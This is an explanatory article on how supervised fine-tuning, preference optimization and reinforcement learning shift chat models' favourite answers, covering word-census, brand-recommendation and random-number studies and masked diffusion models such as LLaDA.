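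Token scores and written text are less likely to agree when a model can refuse to answer or is playing a character. In the surname experiment, several models divided the points when required to, but declined to guess anyone's status when allowed to decline. A chat model may give "pizza" a high probability after "My favourite food is" but answer an open question by writing that it doesn't eat. If it is instructed to speak as a chef from Osaka, it may name a different food. A fairer comparison would give the model the same character and the same permission to decline in both tests, and count refusals separately from foods.

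## What chat training changes in a model's favourite answers

A chat model begins as a base model, which has learned only to continue text, much as BERT has learned only to fill blanks. Developers then train it further to answer questions, and this post-training can change which answer it favours. A probe of the base model could therefore predict the chat model's favourite answer only if the base model already favoured it.

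### The stages of post-training

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, describe three common stages of chat training. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model on instructions paired with good answers. The model learns to predict each token of the answer, with the same kind of penalty for poor predictions as in its earlier training.

The second stage is preference optimization. Here each instruction comes with two answers, one of them marked as better. The usual method in open models is direct preference optimization (DPO), which in its standard form uses this penalty:

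loss = −log σ( β × [ log (p(better) / p₀(better)) − log (p(worse) / p₀(worse)) ] )

Here p is the probability the model currently gives an answer, and p₀ is the probability it gave that answer at the start of the stage. β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty shrinks when the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. People can decide which answer is better, but other language models often do.

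The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In the models discussed below, the reward goes mainly to answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

The Allen Institute for AI has published checkpoints (saved copies) of its OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models after each stage of training. Researchers can use them to ask a model the same question before and after each kind of training. All of these models are causal language models.

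### One word from 105 chat models

In the One-Word Census, Parikh gave each chat model each prompt, such as "Name a tree", eight times. "Oak" made up 95% of all the trees named, "hammer" 95% of the tools and "carrot" 92% of the vegetables. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single word made up at least 80% of the answers. Even "Pick a word", which allows any word in English, produced "serendipity" 46% of the time.

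The models also tended to agree on the second choice. When a model named a condiment other than ketchup, it was mustard 91% of the time. The models still gave similar answers when asked for something unusual. In an earlier round with 44 models, "durian" and "rambutan" together made up 78% of the answers to "Name an unusual fruit".

The one-word limit doesn't explain this. When Parikh removed it and took the first answer in each longer reply, "oak" was still the answer 95% of the time. Names of people were an exception. Picasso was the most common painter in one-word replies, but Vincent van Gogh was the most common in longer ones, perhaps because "Picasso" works better as a single word.

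#### Compared with people

Psychologists have long asked people to list members of a category, such as fruits or tools. Parikh compared the models' answers with the first items that American students listed in about 2004, for 20 categories that both studies covered. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Only 31% of the students listed "oak" first.

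The models mostly left out people's second most common answers. "Orange" was the first fruit that 14% of the students named, but appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers. The clearest reversal was for countries, where two-thirds of the students named the United States, presumably because they lived there, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others.

Pooling eight answers from each model could distort the comparison, since each student counted only once. Parikh therefore also gave each model one vote per category in the 14 categories with full data on people. The top answer then took 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the students'. The two groups had the same top answer in only five of the 14 categories.

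The students are a narrow sample, and they were making lists rather than answering a single question. But a broader group would probably vary more, which would widen the gap. Asking many chat models for a favourite food would therefore be a poor way to estimate how much people's tastes differ.

### Following an answer through training

To find out when this agreement arises, Parikh put the 96 prompts to the saved checkpoints, 20 times each. The table shows how often their answers matched the most common answer of the 105 chat models, in per cent:

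| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1, 32 billion parameters | 23 | 54 | 58 | 57 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 25 | 37 | 43 | 42 |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 5 | 22 | 19 | 18 |

The largest change comes at SFT in all three. But a base model given "Name a tree" may continue with something that isn't an answer, so part of this change comes from the model learning to reply.

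Parikh separated the two by reading the probabilities directly, as a researcher does with a blank and a candidate set. Each category had about six candidates, taken from the chat models' top answers. The base models ranked the chat models' favourite first in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. For the largest OLMo model, the figure was 68% both before and after SFT, but the favourite's share of the candidates' combined probability rose from 44% to 58%.

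This is the best evidence so far that a short probe of an earlier model can predict a chat model's favourite. However, the candidate list came from the chat models' answers, which made the prediction easier. A researcher with only the base model would have to pick "oak" from all the trees, and might do worse.

"Serendipity", by contrast, seems to have become a favourite during SFT. The largest OLMo base model never produced it in 199 attempts at "Pick a word", although that is too few to rule out a small earlier tendency. After SFT it was the top answer, at 14%, and it then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after RL. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples.

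#### Time is a river

Fortier and colleagues tested more directly whether SFT creates favourites or brings out existing ones. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors dealt with the five topics they later tested: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. Even so, the fine-tuned model had a clear favourite image for every topic except hope.

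They then added one metaphor per topic and trained again. When the added metaphor used the model's existing favourite image, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the new metaphors. When it used the sixth most common image, the share was 1% to 12%. Adding a food metaphor beginning "Time is a sandwich" had no effect, and the model went on comparing time to a river.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can strengthen a favourite but not introduce one. Their follow-up weakens the claim that SFT can't introduce a favourite, since the model learned the sandwich metaphor from only five to seven copies. Real SFT data contain millions of examples, so repeated answers of this kind are quite possible.

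The same study found that a few words of context could give base models an assistant's habits without any chat training. After "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", base models gave varied images, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, the Llama base model compared time to a river in 87% of cases, while the OLMo and Qwen base models settled on a thief. A base model's favourite therefore depends on whether the text before the gap sounds like an assistant, and even then it doesn't always match the finished chat model's favourite.

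#### Picking a number

Requests for a random number are a stricter test because no answer is better than any other. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (Samanta, Holtzman and West, 2026) used 15 such tasks, each with 100 lead-ins, including "drum roll... your lucky number is:" and "According to my calculations, the number is". In the base models, the lead-in strongly affected which numbers came up. After SFT it hardly mattered, and the answers closely followed the pattern that one of the 100 lead-ins had already produced in the base model. DPO and RL then mostly concentrated the answers on the same few numbers.

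Samanta and colleagues picked that pattern after the fact because it was the closest of the 100, so some resemblance was bound to appear. Even so, the other base patterns were notably far from it. The result is discouraging for a single probe of a base model, because the chat model's favourite may appear, but only under a wording that the researcher cannot identify in advance.

Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, found a habit that does seem to come from post-training. Ansari compared 15 base models with their finished chat versions, and calculated the probability of every number instead of sampling. The calculation has to include the chance that the reply ends after the number:

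P(n) = p(tokens of n) × p(the reply stops there)

Without the second factor, "1" would also get credit whenever a model was on its way to writing "17".

The chat versions spread their answers less evenly than the base models in all 15 pairs. They also gave far fewer round numbers. Excluding the ends of the range, the chat models gave multiples of ten at 0% to 12% of the rate expected if every number were equally likely, compared with 92% to 112% for the base models.

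But the training did not give the models a common favourite. The probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five. After training, one of Google's Gemma 3 models gave 17 nearly all the probability when the range was 1 to 30 and the reply began with "Answer:". Post-training can thus give one model a strong favourite that another does not share.

### Naming a brand and recommending one

All these tasks require an example, while a question about a favourite requires a judgement. Parikh (2026) compared the two in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, using 102 chat models and 42 kinds of product and service. In three versions of the task, the models had to name, choose or recommend a brand. In a fourth, they recommended brands and then answered "Which one would you pick?"

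| Request | Categories where the most common brand changed | Answers matching the brand the model usually named (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name a brand | – | 89 |
| Choose a brand | 6 of 42 | 73 |
| Recommend a brand | 16 of 42 | 57 |
| Recommend, then pick one | 26 of 42 | 31 |

The models usually named the market leader but picked a smaller or more specialised brand, and they largely picked the same one. For running shoes, they named Nike but picked Brooks. They also picked Firefox over Chrome, DuckDuckGo over Google and Singapore Airlines over Delta. The brand they usually named was still on the model's list of recommendations 83% of the time.

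#### The base models' advice

A base model can't give advice on request, but it can complete a sentence that recommends something. The Tülu base model completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10.

Parikh repeated this for the 16 categories in which the chat models recommended a different brand from the one they named. Phrasing the sentence as advice made the recommended brand more common in seven to ten of them, depending on the base model, and less common in at most one. So the base models had already learned to associate different brands with advice and with description. This may reflect the training text, since people who write recommendations have little reason to mention a brand that readers already know, such as Chrome.

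#### Where the pick moved

To compare the stages, Parikh gave each checkpoint the same list of three brands, started its reply with "I'd pick" and read the probabilities. Parikh then measured how often the chat models' pick would beat the brand they named. After SFT, this rate was within about six points of the base model's. DPO then raised it by 24 points in the smaller OLMo model, 16 in the larger one and 11 in Tülu, and RL left it about the same.

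Everyday categories showed a similar shift. Chat models answer "ketchup" when asked to name a sauce, but "pesto" when asked to choose one. In the smaller OLMo model, the probability of choosing "pesto" rose from 5% in the base model to 27% after SFT and 67% after DPO, while "ketchup" fell from 72% to 6%. A probe of the base model would therefore have predicted the chat model's choice incorrectly.

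These figures are probabilities, and a model's written answers can differ from them, just as they can differ from first-token scores. When Parikh had the smaller OLMo model write out its picks from its own lists of brands, the share matching the chat models' pick rose only from 34% to 36% at DPO, then to 42% after RL. In the other two models, the written picks also moved at DPO. The evidence that DPO is the decisive stage is therefore weaker for the smaller OLMo model, which had the most striking sauce result.

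It isn't clear how DPO has this effect, because the brands hardly appear in its training data. In 260,000 pairs of answers used for OLMo, Parikh found only three in which the better answer to a request for advice named the chat models' pick, and one in which the worse answer did. Parikh suspects that the models used to judge the answers pass on their preferences indirectly. There is some support for this from Tülu, where DPO moved the model's picks 8 points towards the recommendations of GPT-4o, which had rated the answers in its training data. However, the test used a later version of GPT-4o than the one that did the rating, and a similar test on OLMo, which had no single judge, found no clear effect.

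### Why the studies credit different stages

The census points to SFT and the study of taste points to DPO, but they measure different changes. The census counts how often a model that has to name something gives the same answer as other chat models. That count rises a great deal when a model learns to reply with a single word, which happens during SFT. The study of taste measures which of two brands is more likely, and it supplies the list and the start of the reply, so it works even on a base model.

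The two agree fairly well where they overlap. When the census ranked a fixed set of candidates, SFT made the favourite more dominant in the largest model but did not make it the favourite in more categories. SFT also left most picks from the brand lists unchanged. A model only had to answer the question to produce "oak", but producing "pesto" required a change in which answer it treats as better.

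The content of the training data also affects how much variety a model loses. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared two versions of the smaller OLMo model that went through the same three training stages with different data. They measured variety as how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. The version trained to reason at length lost 62% of the base model's variety at SFT and 4% at DPO. The version trained for ordinary chat lost 38% at SFT and 23% at DPO.

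Karouzos and colleagues link the first version's early loss to its SFT data, which came from only two other models. The comparison is confounded because the ordinary chat version started from the other version's SFT checkpoint. But it does show that the same procedure, whether SFT or DPO, can have quite different effects.

### Description and advice in a probe

In a fill-in-the-blank probe, "A well-known food is [MASK]." calls for an example, while "If you want a good dinner, I recommend [MASK]." calls for a judgement. A model can answer the two differently, so someone who wants to predict what a chat model would recommend should use the second kind of sentence. A contrast score between the two would show which foods are more likely as recommendations than as examples.

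Even then the prediction may fail, because post-training can move the answer to the second question further. Very small differences in wording may also not be enough, since base models hardly distinguished "name" from "choose" in the everyday categories, although chat models did.

"My favourite food is [MASK]." falls somewhere between description and advice. It expresses an unknown writer's judgement but doesn't advise the reader. None of these studies tested such a sentence or a masked language model, so it is unknown whether BERT would separate description from advice as the Tülu base model did.

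### Masked models that hold a conversation

Unlike BERT, some masked language models can chat. *BERT Is Already a Denoiser* (2026) describes how Wang and Cho generated sentences with BERT by repeatedly hiding single tokens and filling them in again. Newer masked diffusion models are trained from the start to generate text by filling in hidden tokens.

The best-known example is LLaDA, a model with eight billion parameters that Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained from scratch. Its training differs from BERT's mainly in how much text is hidden. Instead of keeping to BERT's fixed 15%, the software draws a share t at random between 0 and 1 for each text, then hides each token with probability t. The penalty for one text is:

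loss = −(1/t) Σ log p(x_i | visible tokens), where the sum runs over the hidden positions i.

Dividing by t makes up for the larger number of hidden tokens when t is high. Sometimes nearly all the tokens are hidden, so the model also learns to write a passage with almost no visible text.

To produce a reply, the software puts a row of mask tokens after the user's question. LLaDA predicts all of them at once. The software keeps the predictions with the highest probabilities, masks the rest again and repeats the process until no masks remain. For supervised fine-tuning, Nie and colleagues used 4.5 million pairs of instructions and replies and masked tokens only in the replies. In one sample conversation, LLaDA quoted the opening of a Robert Frost poem, then translated it into Chinese and German on request.

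Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) later scaled diffusion language models up to 100 billion parameters in *LLaDA2.0*, and *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a stronger, better-trained model of LLaDA's original size.

A BERT-family model can also become a chatbot. In *dLLM*, Zhou, Chen and Tong (2026) fine-tuned ModernBERT, an updated version of BERT, on instructions and replies without changing its design. The larger of their two chatbots scored 29.6% on the MMLU knowledge test, where guessing would score about 25%, so its knowledge is too limited for it to stand in for a modern chat model.

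#### Do their blanks match their conversation?

Unlike BERT, these models can both fill in blanks and hold a conversation. A researcher could have LLaDA fill in "My favourite food is [MASK]." and then ask it in a chat what its favourite food is. No published study seems to have done this, for favourites or for feelings. A test on the original LLaDA would miss the stage at which "pesto" gained the most in OLMo, because the original LLaDA went through SFT but neither preference optimization nor RL.

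Results from causal models may not carry over to masked models. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared 1,000 short stories from a model of each type. The causal model repeatedly began stories with "Once upon a time, there was a", while the masked model's openings varied far more. The paper attributes this to the masked model's ability to write the middle of a story before the beginning. But the two models also had different randomness settings, and only the masked model had a repetition penalty, so writing order may not be the whole cause.

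The closest evidence to a direct comparison concerns facts. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) changed individual facts inside LLaDA and a similar model called Dream, using one statement of each new fact. With their best method, both models then filled the blank in the original statement with the new answer at least 97.6% of the time. The models did much worse on questions they had to answer freely. Of 2,272 such questions that each model had previously got entirely wrong, LLaDA was at least partly right on 32.5% after the change and Dream on 44.6%. Rewording the questions lowered these figures to 25.5% and 39.3%.

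The direction of the question mattered too. When the researchers changed only LLaDA's prediction of a statement's object, its score on questions that gave the object and asked for the subject stayed at about 22%. The score rose to 63% when they also changed its prediction of the subject and used many partly hidden versions of the statement.

Their explanation is that the model's first layer mixes the wording of the relation into the vector for the visible name, and later layers use that mixture to look up the fact, so two sentences about the same fact can lead to different lookups. This would also help explain why a preference found with one fill-in-the-blank sentence might not appear in a conversation.

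The gap between 97.6% and 32.5% is only a rough guide, because the two figures come from different sets of facts. A fact inserted by editing may also be tied more closely to one sentence than a fact that appeared many times in the training data. An answer such as "pizza", a widely discussed food, could therefore carry over from fill-in-the-blank prompts to conversation much better than these edited facts did.
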